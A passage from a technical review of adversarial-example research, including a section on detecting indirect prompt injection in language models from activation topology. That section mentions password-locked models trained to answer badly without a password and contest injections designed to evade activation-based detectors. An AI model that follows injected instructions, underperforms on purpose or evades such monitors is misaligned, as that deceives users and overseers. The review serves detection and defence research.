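In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) added projected gradient descent and two more datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They measured how often a separate classifier could name an image's true class from its graph, rather than a detection rate. The classifier succeeded 70% to 83% of the time on attacked MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, all of which the networks misclassified. Most attacked images produced graphs with more long-lasting edges than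 the originals did, but the extra edges were not typical of the target class. Gebhart and colleagues conclude that attacks alter the activity produced by the original image and do not imitate the target class.

The recovery rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the graph starts at the pixels, which the attack barely changes, and the separate classifier may have worked largely from the picture itself. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not that classifier. As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same length as each perturbation, and the graphs changed differently. This rules out the size of the input change as the explanation for the attack's effect on the graphs. But an attack probably changes the activations more than random noise does, and the control does not correct for that.

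In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) argue that ordinary images use a few well-trained connections, while attacks exploit the many connections that training barely strengthened. Their attack detector keeps only those weak connections, between 2.5% and 30% of the total in the layers they examined, and learns only from unaltered images.

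They report AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. Guessing scores 0.5. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, their topological detector scored 0.873 against projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01, compared with 0.776 for a detector based on local dimension and 0.712 for one based on distance from typical activations. On CIFAR-10, the three detectors scored about the same. On CIFAR-100, the topological and local-dimension detectors barely detected two of the three attacks.

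Goibert and colleagues also gave a detector the same edge weights without persistent homology, and it did well only on small networks or simple attacks. This result favours the topological summary, but the summary also discards which edge has which weight, and that simplification alone might help. A sorted list of the edge weights would be a fairer comparison.

Their detector worked almost as well on adversarially trained networks. Successful attacks therefore leave similar traces in brittle and more robust networks, so the traces do not explain why one kind is easier to attack. A small pruning test comes closer to testing the cause. Removing some of the weak connections from one MNIST network seemed to make it somewhat more robust, and 67% pruning was among the better settings. Goibert and colleagues' explanation for the potential benefit is geometric rather than topological. The slope of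 an output is a sum over all active paths from the input, so removing paths can make the slope gentler.

### Clouds of attacked images

In *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning*, Magai and Ayzenberg (2022) tracked point clouds of activations through MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier they trained on computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of building. They attacked it with two fast gradient methods and raised the perturbation budget to make the attacks more successful.

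Magai and Ayzenberg's main measurement is the total lifetime of all the separate pieces in a cloud. This total equals the length of the shortest tree of straight lines that joins all the points, so halving every activation halves it. The total fell throughout the network as the attacks became more successful, and so did the total lifetime of the loops. They attribute this to attacked images forming dense clusters near the boundaries of the target classes.

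They also estimated dimension from how the tree's length grows with the number of points n. In d dimensions the length grows like n^((d−1)/d), so quadrupling n doubles it on a surface but multiplies it by about 3.7 in 20 dimensions. The attacks raised the estimated dimension of the images themselves, as random noise would. Magai and Ayzenberg did not build a detector, so they give no detection rate.

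### Language models

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) studied clouds of activations in six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Phi-3, Mistral, Mixtral and Llama 3 families. Their main attack was indirect prompt injection, in which a document that the model retrieves contains instructions the user never gave. Unlike an adversarial example, this attack adds whole passages of text and has no perturbation budget.

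For each prompt, they recorded the activations at the last token, the final piece of text the model reads. At each of five layers, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 samples of 4,096 attacked ones, then summarized the persistent homology of each sample in 41 numbers. After removing redundant numbers, they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 70% of the samples. It correctly labeled all remaining samples as clean or attacked, in every model and layer.

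The attacked clouds were generally more spread out, with pieces merging at larger distances. They also tended to have fewer loops, which formed later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression". However, the number of loops showed no consistent trend in the largest Llama model, and in the last layer of the smallest Phi-3 model the attacked clouds had 136 more loops than the clean ones. For images, by contrast, Magai and Ayzenberg found that more successful attacks made the clouds denser.

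The perfect score applies to samples of thousands of prompts, not to single prompts. If some measurement differed between clean and attacked prompts by a tenth of its standard deviation, the best cut-off would correctly classify 52% of single prompts but 99.9% of averages over 4,096 prompts. The real difference must be larger, because samples of only 100 prompts were enough for perfect separation in the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B.

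Detection here doesn't require persistent homology. A linear method applied to single activation vectors was 99.5% accurate in the first layer of Mistral 7B and 100% accurate in the other four layers tested. Fay and colleagues accept that linear methods separate the prompts well, and they value the topological measurements as a description of how the two clouds differ.

Much of that description is about distance. The most informative number was the average distance at which pieces merge, which is the length of Magai and Ayzenberg's tree divided by the number of mergers. In the last layer of Mistral 7B, loops in the attacked clouds formed at distances 14.7 greater on average but lasted only 0.32 longer. Enlarging the clean cloud would produce both changes if its loops lasted for about 2% of the distance at which they formed. Enlargement can't explain why the attacked clouds had 166 fewer loops,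 but a more uneven spread of points might.

### The controls

Fay and colleagues measured how evenly neighbouring activations spread across directions, comparing clean prompts with other clean prompts and attacked prompts with other attacked prompts. The differences were close to zero. This rules out sampling noise as the explanation for the difference between clean and attacked prompts, but does not correct for scale.

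In a separate analysis, the researchers plotted each unit as a point in the plane, using its activations in two successive layers as coordinates. They did this for each of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked prompts, and rescaled the activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to remove differences in mean and variance. The total lifetime of the loops still differed between clean and attacked prompts, and the difference disappeared when they shuffled the units. But activations in successive layers are strongly correlated, so the points lie close to a diagonal line. An attack that only changed the strength of this correlation would change the loops by widening or narrowing the strip of points, and shuffling would remove that difference too.

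They also tested models trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. The classifier again separated the two conditions perfectly, but in Mistral 7B the direction of the main difference reversed between early and late layers. The prompts themselves differed, since only one set contained the password.

A final test used injections from a public contest, some of which contestants designed to evade a detector based on activations. The clean cloud had 12 loops and the attacked cloud had 4. However, the clean cloud started with 64 pieces and the attacked cloud with 50, so the clouds apparently contained different numbers of points, and smaller clouds tend to have fewer loops. The average merging distance, the most informative number in the main experiment, fell from 55.4 to 51.7 instead of rising. Fay and colleagues attribute the fall to a few pieces that merged very early, and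 note that the median rose.

### Evidence from 2026

Later work gives reasons for caution, without repeating the experiment by Fay and colleagues. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) warns that treating 64 overlapping samples as independent greatly overstates the statistical significance of differences. The same concern applies to the 2025 experiment. Its 64 samples per class required 262,144 draws from a test set of about 62,000 prompts, so the training and test samples must have shared many prompts.

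Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, compared persistent homology with simpler statistics on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent texts. Kaleche artificially deformed the embeddings while preserving their covariance, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The total lifetime of topological features detected 75% of these changes at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while another common topological summary detected none. Kurtosis, a statistic based on the fourth powers of distances from the centre, worked at least as well, and the topological method required 116 times as much computation. When an attacker tuned the changes to evade the simpler statistics, both kurtosis and persistent homology failed to detect them, but a test that compared the samples at a suitable distance scale succeeded.

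Other 2026 studies found no clear boundary between attacked and harmless text. *SALLIE* (2026) reports that image attacks formed fairly coherent groups in a model's activations, while text attacks overlapped more with harmless text. In *TERM* (2026), the pattern changed with the harmless prompts chosen for comparison, and no single region contained every family of attack. Both studies reduced the activations to two dimensions, which can make separate groups appear to overlap. Still, the choice of harmless prompts could also affect the differences that Fay and colleagues measured.

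### Symptom or cause

A successful attack changes a network's output, so it must also change some of the activations. A sensitive enough measurement will detect that change, whatever made the network brittle. Evidence for a topological cause would have to come from the network before the attack, for example from its activations on clean inputs. Apart from the pruning test, these studies mainly compare inputs after an attack.

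The changes may not depend on whether the attack works. Fay and colleagues sorted injections by whether the models carried them out, refused them or ignored them, then measured how evenly neighbouring activations spread across directions. In the middle layers, injections that the models carried out tended to score higher than clean prompts, but so did those they ignored, even though those attacks had failed. Refused injections usually scored lower than clean prompts. The measure is not topological, but repeating the comparison with persistent homology would be straightforward.

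The added text is another possible cause. The injections came from several collections of harmful or unrelated tasks, and more varied text may produce a more spread-out cloud even if the model follows none of the instructions. Adding harmless passages of similar length and variety to the clean prompts would test this.

### Matching distances and norms

To separate topology from scale and spread, researchers would have to match the clouds before comparing them. Both clouds need the same number of points, preferably from paired prompts. Rescaling every activation vector to the same length removes differences in norm, and then dividing the distances in each cloud by their average removes differences in overall scale. Differences in norm can be a problem when comparing harmless prompts with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *Jailbreaking Leaves a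 Trace* (2026) compares the size of activations for these two kinds of prompt layer by layer.

In the four-point example, dividing by the average distance makes the small and large squares identical. The rectangle still differs, with an average merging distance of 0.70 compared with 0.88 for the squares. Whitening, which gives the cloud equal variance in every direction, turns the rectangle into a square. If the difference between clean and attacked clouds disappears after these steps, it came from norm, scale or spread. If it remains, topology becomes a more plausible explanation, although curvature or uneven density could also be the cause. Researchers can't match every distance between points, because persistent homology depends only on those distances and would then give identical results.

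A real hole can still be detected when two datasets have the same mean, covariance and kurtosis. Kaleche constructed a ring and a filled disc that match on these statistics. In samples of 1,200 points, the longest-lived loop lasted 0.455 in the ring and 0.118 in the disc.

Whitening would fail at the sample size Fay and colleagues used. If 4,096 points in 4,096 dimensions are in general position, whitening them with their own covariance makes every pair of points equally far apart, which erases all differences between clouds, including topological ones. Researchers would first have to reduce the activations to far fewer dimensions or estimate the covariance from a much larger set of prompts.

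## Experiments that change dimension, curvature or folding

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from photographs, reduces the slope and curvature of the loss, and lowers the estimated dimension of the perceptual manifolds. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington et al., 2023) reports that it also greatly straightens the path that a network's activations follow as an image gradually changes, while training for robustness to image shifts hardly straightens it. Any of these changes could cause the robustness or merely accompany it, so experiments that change one property and hold the others fixed give stronger evidence.

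A clean test of dimension would add coordinates without adding information or changing the gap between classes relative to the size of the images. A clean test of curvature or merging would work without changing the slope of the loss or the margin. No experiment below meets all of these conditions, so it matters what else each one changed.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues changed the number of pixels while keeping the subject of each picture the same. They used three datasets:

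- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the number of coordinates ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. At each size they trained four designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder. Each design had four versions: undefended, adversarially trained, with JPEG-compressed inputs, and with denoised inputs. They trained 64 networks on each of three datasets, or 192 in all.

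The attack was projected gradient descent with up to 5,000 steps and practically no limit on perturbation size. The team tuned it to find small perturbations, and it stopped as soon as the label changed. They measured each perturbation by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per coordinate, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For each network, they found the MSE needed to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had originally classified correctly.

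That threshold fell as resolution rose. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the threshold for the most robust network at each size fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, all 32 combinations of design and defence had a lower threshold at 400 pixels than at 64, by factors of about 5 to about 340.

### How small a space image classes fill

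High-dimensional geometry might seem to predict this result, but the concentration bound applies only if a class is spread thinly over the cube of images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested that condition. For each class, they found the main perpendicular directions of variation and drew the smallest box along those directions that held every image. If the box has volume V in n dimensions, they define

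λ = −ln(V) / n,

so the typical side of the box has length e^(−λ).

The average λ for a VegSeed class rose from 0.80 with 32×32-pixel images to 2.91 with 96×96-pixel images, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The average rose from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB.

These values make the bound uninformative in practice. It can guarantee something only when the MSE exceeds roughly λ/π. For VegSeed, this threshold is about 0.25 at 32 pixels, equivalent to changing every coordinate by half its full range, and about 0.93 at 96 pixels. The attacks typically needed an MSE between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

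Part of the rise in λ probably comes from the method. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than n images, so the team made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. That gives about ten images per dimension at 32 pixels but barely more than one at 96. Even for data with equal variance in every direction, random-matrix theory implies that such a drop would raise λ by about 0.4. Altered copies of the same photograph also resemble one another, which could increase the error. The bound is still vacuous, because even 0.80 is more than 2,000 times too large for an MSE of 10⁻⁴.

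The measurement also provides little evidence about whether a robust classifier exists. The whole VegSeed dataset had a λ of 2.31 at 96 pixels, not far below the class average of 2.91. Most of the shrinkage is therefore common to all the pictures, perhaps because neighbouring pixels in a sharp photograph tend to be alike. A robust classifier also needs the classes to be far apart, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that separation generally intractable to measure for real images.

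### What "easier to attack" means

MSE averages the squared change over all n coordinates, so the L2 norm of a perturbation is √(n × MSE). When the side of a square image grows from 64 to 400 pixels, n grows 39-fold, and the L2 norm rises unless the MSE falls at least 39-fold. The table converts some of the 90% thresholds from MSE to L2 norm.

| Dataset and network | MSE at 64 pixels | MSE at 400 pixels | L2 at 64 pixels | L2 at 400 pixels |
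|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP-based, undefended | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, undefended | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, undefended | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 | 0.16 |

For the CLIP-based network on VegSeed, the MSE fell tenfold but the L2 length roughly doubled. On Food-30, the L2 length rose for all sixteen combinations of design and defence. On ResynthDB, it rose for eight, stayed level for one and fell for seven, all MobileNets or ResNet-50s. The larger pictures would therefore usually be harder to attack with a fixed L2 budget.

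MSE is still a fairer measure than L2 here, because enlarging pictures from 64 to 400 pixels multiplies every L2 distance between them by about 6.25. If only the scale had changed, the perturbation needed would also have grown 6.25 times. For the CLIP-based network it only doubled, so the boundary was about a third as far away relative to the distances between pictures. "Easier to attack" therefore means that a fainter change is enough, even though the absolute L2 distance to the boundary grew. At 400 pixels, the change to that network's input averaged about a tenth of a grey level, faint enough that saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit format could round much of it away. Neither MSE nor L2 determines the L-infinity size, since small changes everywhere can give the same MSE as large changes to a few pixels.

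### Whether dimension is the cause

More input coordinates do not force a classifier to tolerate less MSE. A classifier of 256-pixel pictures can average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the result to a network trained on 64-pixel pictures made the same way. Averaging never increases the MSE of a perturbation, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the combined classifier tolerates at least as much MSE as the 64-pixel network. It loses the fine detail and usually some accuracy, since the networks trained on larger pictures tended to classify unaltered images better. The extra brittleness of the high-resolution networks must therefore come from how they use the detail.

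Other things changed along with the number of coordinates. The three convolutional designs had new weights at every resolution. The CLIP encoder's weights stayed fixed, but it resizes every picture to 224 × 224, so its input always has 150,528 coordinates. Raising the picture resolution from 64 to 400 gave the attacker finer control over that input. The MSE also fell most on ResynthDB, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that classification relies on weaker cues. They leave open whether geometry, the structure of real images or the networks are mainly responsible.

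They also studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. They proved that in high dimensions this takes a perturbation hardly larger than one that produces any wrong label, but the proof applies only to a class with limited peak density, so it fails for real images, as the original bound does. On VegSeed, producing a chosen label took 3.8 times the MSE of producing an arbitrary one at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. It showed no steady trend on ResynthDB, where it dropped from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels but was 3.9 at 400.

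### Penalising curvature

After finding that adversarial training lowers the curvature of the loss, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether low curvature produces the robustness. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty during training:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and hz is a short step in the direction that an L-infinity attack would take first. The penalty is small when the gradient barely changes along this step. Unlike adversarial training, it does not require the network to label the shifted image correctly. The researchers took normally trained networks and trained them with this penalty for 20 more passes through the data.

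The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of projected gradient descent for the attacked images.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

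On SVHN, with a larger budget of 12/255, CURE raised accuracy under attack from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked that the penalty had not just made the network's gradients useless to the attack. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 40 or 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that doesn't use gradients was less effective, leaving accuracy at 44.5%.

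The robustness gains from CURE and a related defence held up when *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested them with AutoAttack. Of the 49 non-random models tested, 13 fell more than 10 percentage points below their published robust accuracy, and 8 of those fell more than 30. The CURE WideResNet lost 2.9 points and kept 38.5%, while standard adversarial training lost 3.0 and kept 44.0%. The related defence, by Qin and colleagues, trains the loss to be nearly linear around each image. It kept 52.8%, the same as its published figure.

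### Separating curvature from slope

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature causes the robustness of adversarially trained networks and is not a by-product. Their experiment supports this only if CURE does not change the slope, because a gentler slope would also make a network more robust.

In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) separated the curvature of the loss from its slope. They divided the curvature by the slope to get a relative curvature, which does not change when the loss is multiplied by a constant. To lower it, they replaced ReLU with a smooth function whose sharpness the network learns, penalised that sharpness, and limited how far each layer can stretch its input. In other networks they penalised the slope, either alone or together with these changes. They trained the networks on CIFAR-100 and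 attacked them using projected gradient descent with an L2 budget.

| Training | Slope of the loss | Relative curvature | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| Gentle slope | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gentle slope | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% |
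| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% |

Cutting the relative curvature to about a quarter of its original value, with the slope nearly unchanged, raised accuracy under attack by less than two percentage points. Another low-curvature method in the same study, which combines a smooth activation with a penalty on large weights, raised it by 0.1 points. Penalising the slope raised it by 22 points. That penalty also lowered the curvature, but it remained higher than in the networks that had gained almost nothing, so the slope must account for most of the improvement.

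CURE more than halved the slope, bringing it to the same value as the direct slope penalty did, and gave almost the same accuracy under attack. Much of CURE's effect may therefore come from the gentler slope, which weakens the case that curvature is the main cause.

Lowering curvature still helps when the slope is already small. Adding the low-curvature method to the slope penalty raised accuracy from 38.1% to 42.7%, although the slope became slightly steeper. This fits the second-order formula, in which curvature matters more when the slope is small.

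Perhaps the low-curvature networks were not flat enough for the test to be decisive. A relative curvature of 70 means that the slope can change by its own size within a distance of about 1/70, or 0.014, and the attack could move the input fourteen times that far. The attacks were also mild, with an L2 budget of 0.2, less than half the 0.5 that Croce and Hein used on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used only three-step attacks of size 0.1. Repeating the comparison with AutoAttack at the usual budgets would be useful.

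### Curvature in the activation function

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied curvature at its source. One of their activation functions is

σ(x) = ln(1 + e^(αx)) / α,

a smoothed ReLU whose bend at zero becomes sharper as α increases. Its largest second derivative is α/4. They trained networks adversarially with different values of α and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255.

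Robustness peaked when the activation function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best activation function tested reached 54.8%, against 51.4% for ReLU, whose bend is infinitely sharp. Functions with a gentler bend than those in the 4 to 10 range also did worse. The peak appeared in both network designs, both datasets and all three methods of adversarial training, though each setting had only one training run.

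The result goes against the rule that less curvature means more robustness. Yu and colleagues explain the lower side of the peak by arguing that functions that bend too gently limit what a network can express. But changing α is equivalent to multiplying a function's input by a constant and dividing its output by the same constant. A network can absorb both factors into its weights, so every value of α allows exactly the same decision boundaries. The peak must therefore reflect how training proceeds from the usual starting weights. Yu and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights rather than the input, and only in networks without adversarial training.

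Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on new images if training goes on too long. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely prevented this.

### Networks that cannot merge inputs

A classifier that carries a full copy of the image through its layers, as in the earlier example, can be brittle without merging any inputs. Three other kinds of network are designed never to merge inputs. An invertible network uses only steps it can undo exactly. A normalising flow is an invertible network that turns a complicated data distribution into a simple one. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) moves the activations according to a learned velocity, and two different starting points never end at the same place as long as the velocity does not change too abruptly.

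All three can be brittle too, as the chessboard from the dimpled manifold model shows. Take the map

(x, y, z) → (x, y, z + sin(πx) · sin(πy) / 10)

and label each point by the sign of the last coordinate. The map is easy to undo, since x and y survive unchanged and reveal how much to subtract from the last coordinate. Invertible networks and flows often use steps of this form. A neural ODE computes the same map if z drifts at the speed sin(πx) · sin(πy) / 10 for one unit of time while x and y stay still.

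The labels come from the brittle chessboard classifier with K = 10, whose boundary passes 0.1 from the centre of each square. The map merges no points, preserves the topology of the whole space, and changes distances by at most 17%. The brittleness comes from the last step, which uses only the coordinate in which the classes are close together.

The same classifier's label also stays the same under some changes that should alter it. If a point at the centre of a red square moves one unit sideways, to the centre of the neighbouring blue square, and then 0.2 up, its last coordinate is 0.1 before and after the move. The classifier therefore still labels it red, although it is now 0.2 from a blue centre and more than 1 from the red one. Jacobsen and colleagues call this kind of fault excessive invariance. Invertible layers do not prevent it, because the final decision still reduces many coordinates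 to one label.

Large networks can also classify well without mapping different inputs to the same activations in their layers. Behrmann and colleagues cite a network by Jacobsen and colleagues that is invertible up to its last layer and performed well on ImageNet. It reacts so weakly to changes in many directions that recovering the input from its activations is very unstable. Behrmann and colleagues expect the same instability from activation functions that never merge two values, such as leaky ReLU and ELU, which squeeze negative inputs together instead of setting them all to zero.

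Yu and colleagues' comparison of activation functions happens to test this substitution. After the same adversarial training, a ResNet-18 had 51.37% accuracy under AutoAttack with ReLU, 51.24% with leaky ReLU and 43.11% with ELU. Using an activation function that doesn't merge inputs therefore did not improve robustness. The test is incomplete, because a layer can still merge inputs if it has fewer outputs than inputs, and leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 nearly merges them anyway.

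Another possible test is to compare images within a single network. Behrmann and colleagues trained a network on MNIST whose first layer had 3,500 ReLU units. When at least 784 units were active, matching the number of pixels, their activations normally determined the image uniquely. When fewer than about 720 were active, infinitely many inputs, some arbitrarily far from the image, gave the same activations. Both cases occurred among the test images. If merging inputs caused brittleness, images in the second group should be easier to attack, other things being equal.

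Neural ODEs have looked robust in some tests, but researchers dispute whether hidden gradients were the reason. Solvers compute a neural ODE's output in small steps, and many choose the step sizes separately for each input. The gradient that an attacker calculates through such a solver can be misleading even when the decision boundary is close to the input. Gradient-based attacks can make a network look far more robust than it is. In Croce and Hein's results, one defence, which was not a neural ODE, kept 89.5% accuracy under one gradient-based attack and 0.0% under another that differed mainly in the loss it used. A claim that neural ODEs are robust therefore needs to be tested with several kinds of attack, including some that don't use gradients. If the claim survived those tests, it would show that these networks can be robust, but the chessboard flow would still be brittle.

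### Preserving distances within each class

Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2022), in *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness*, start from a topological argument. Ordinary classifiers break up the structure of the data, and they argue that such maps are unlikely to be robust. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

(β / N²) · Σ (d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − d(Φ(xᵢ), Φ(xⱼ)))².

The sum runs over pairs of training inputs from the same class, N is the number of inputs, and Φ(x) is the network's representation of x. The penalty is zero when the network preserves every distance within a class, and β sets its strength.

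The first experiment used two linked rings in three dimensions. Ordinary training destroyed the rings' structure. With the penalty, the network separated the rings and kept each one almost intact, which is possible because rings linked in three dimensions can slip past each other in four. A network can therefore separate entangled classes without changing the topology of each class.

On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose markedly as β increased. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 97.0% without the penalty to 95.9% at β = 1 and 88.2% at β = 10.

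Beshkov and colleagues attribute the improvement to gentler slopes, since a map that preserves distances cannot stretch anything. This reasoning applies only to movements within a class. The penalty compares whole training images, and two images of the same digit are usually much further apart than an image and its adversarial version. A network can therefore satisfy the penalty and still be steep in directions that lead away from the set of digit images. The chessboard map shows that even nearly preserving every distance in the space does not prevent adversarial brittleness if the final decision uses a coordinate with a small margin.

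Preserving distances also preserves topology, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. A useful control would be a network that keeps each class's pieces and loops intact but can stretch them. If the improvement disappeared in that network, preserving distances would be responsible for it.

### Compacting classes layer by layer

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained networks with almost the opposite aim. They want inputs of the same class close together and different classes far apart, and they train one layer at a time, freezing each before starting the next. Each layer's loss combines the usual classification error with

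| d_F / d_B − α |,

where d_F measures distances between inputs of different classes, d_B measures distances between inputs of the same class, and α is the desired ratio, slightly above 1.

Their idea follows earlier work on correlations. Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, measured how fast the variance of each layer's activations falls from one main direction to the next. A fast fall means that a few broad patterns dominate and fine details matter little. On MNIST, variance fell faster in deeper layers, and these layers tolerated more random noise, but under a deliberate attack the relationship between the rate of fall and accuracy reversed at some point. Jiang and colleagues added the noise to each layer's own input, so the deeper layers' tolerance does not show that the whole network tolerates a perturbed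 image.

Ren and colleagues changed the geometry directly and perturbed the images themselves. On MNIST and small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, their networks classified unaltered images about as well as conventionally trained networks and lost accuracy more slowly under attack. Accuracy fell more slowly when they classified from deeper layers. The ratio d_F / d_B ignores overall scale, so it doesn't directly limit slopes. They also trained the networks layer by layer, so a fair comparison would include layerwise training without the distance term.

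One of these methods keeps each class as spread out as it was, the other draws it together, and both seem to improve robustness. Perhaps they share some other effect, such as gentler slopes. The attacks may also have been too weak to show whether both methods work. Ren and colleagues used random noise and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Beshkov and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method and ten steps of projected gradient descent. A single-step attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, at a budget of 4/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy against the single-step attack and 0.2% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

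Geometric training of this kind has failed under stronger attacks before. A 2019 defence by Mustafa and colleagues also pushes the classes apart inside the network. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.3%, which Croce and Hein's attacks reduced to 0.28%.

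## Experiments that trace brittleness to learned features

In the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, penalising the slope of the loss improved robustness far more than lowering its curvature did. That raises the question of why ordinary training produces such steep slopes. Several explanations attribute the steepness to what a network learns, without appealing to the shape of its data or its decision regions.

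### Adding up small changes

A linear classifier computes w·x + b and answers according to the sign. An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε does best by moving every coordinate in the direction its weight favours, which changes the output by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Here ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. Suppose a classifier of MNIST digits has 784 weights of size 0.1 and ε is 0.25. Each pixel contributes 0.025, for a total of 19.6. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most contributions would cancel and the total would typically be about 0.7.

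The attack can change the answer once ε‖w‖₁ exceeds |w·x + b|, so the L-infinity distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a perturbation of twice this size, which reverses the sign of the output exactly when b is 0.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked linear classifiers in this way. Logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s, but 99% of those attacked at ε = 0.25. On all ten digits, a linear classifier got 99.9% of attacked images wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, which is a large change, but people can still read the digits.

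This is a serious problem for the folding claim, because logistic regression has no hidden layer and so can't fold anything. Its decision regions are two half-spaces, which have no holes. A classifier can therefore be very brittle without folding or complicated topology, although either might still make a deep network more brittle.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this brittleness to the nearly linear units that make deep networks easy to train. For comparison, they tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near a learned centre. It misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence on those errors was only 1.2%. They could not find a deeper network of this general kind that both resisted attacks and fitted its training data well.

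*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the direction of a single-step attack crosses more linear regions than a random direction does, and concludes that networks are not linear enough for the linear explanation of adversarial examples to work. But the slope of a ReLU network can stay nearly the same across many regions, so counting crossings is not enough to refute the explanation.

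A bigger gap in the explanation is that linearity doesn't guarantee that ‖w‖₁ is large compared with the output, as Tanay and Griffin show with a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Linearity lets small changes add up, but the data and the training determine whether the total is enough to change the answer.

### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks respond sharply to some patterns because doing so makes them more accurate. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains correlated after the worst allowed perturbation.

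They analyse a model with two normally distributed classes. In a small example, the first coordinate, x₁, averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, x₂, averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the coordinates vary independently within each class and the classes are equally common, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 84.1% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 40x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.125 from the centre of each class, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only x₁.

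This boundary is tilted along a direction in which the data vary little, as in Tanay and Griffin's account. They attribute the tilt to overfitting, but here it makes the classifier better on new data.

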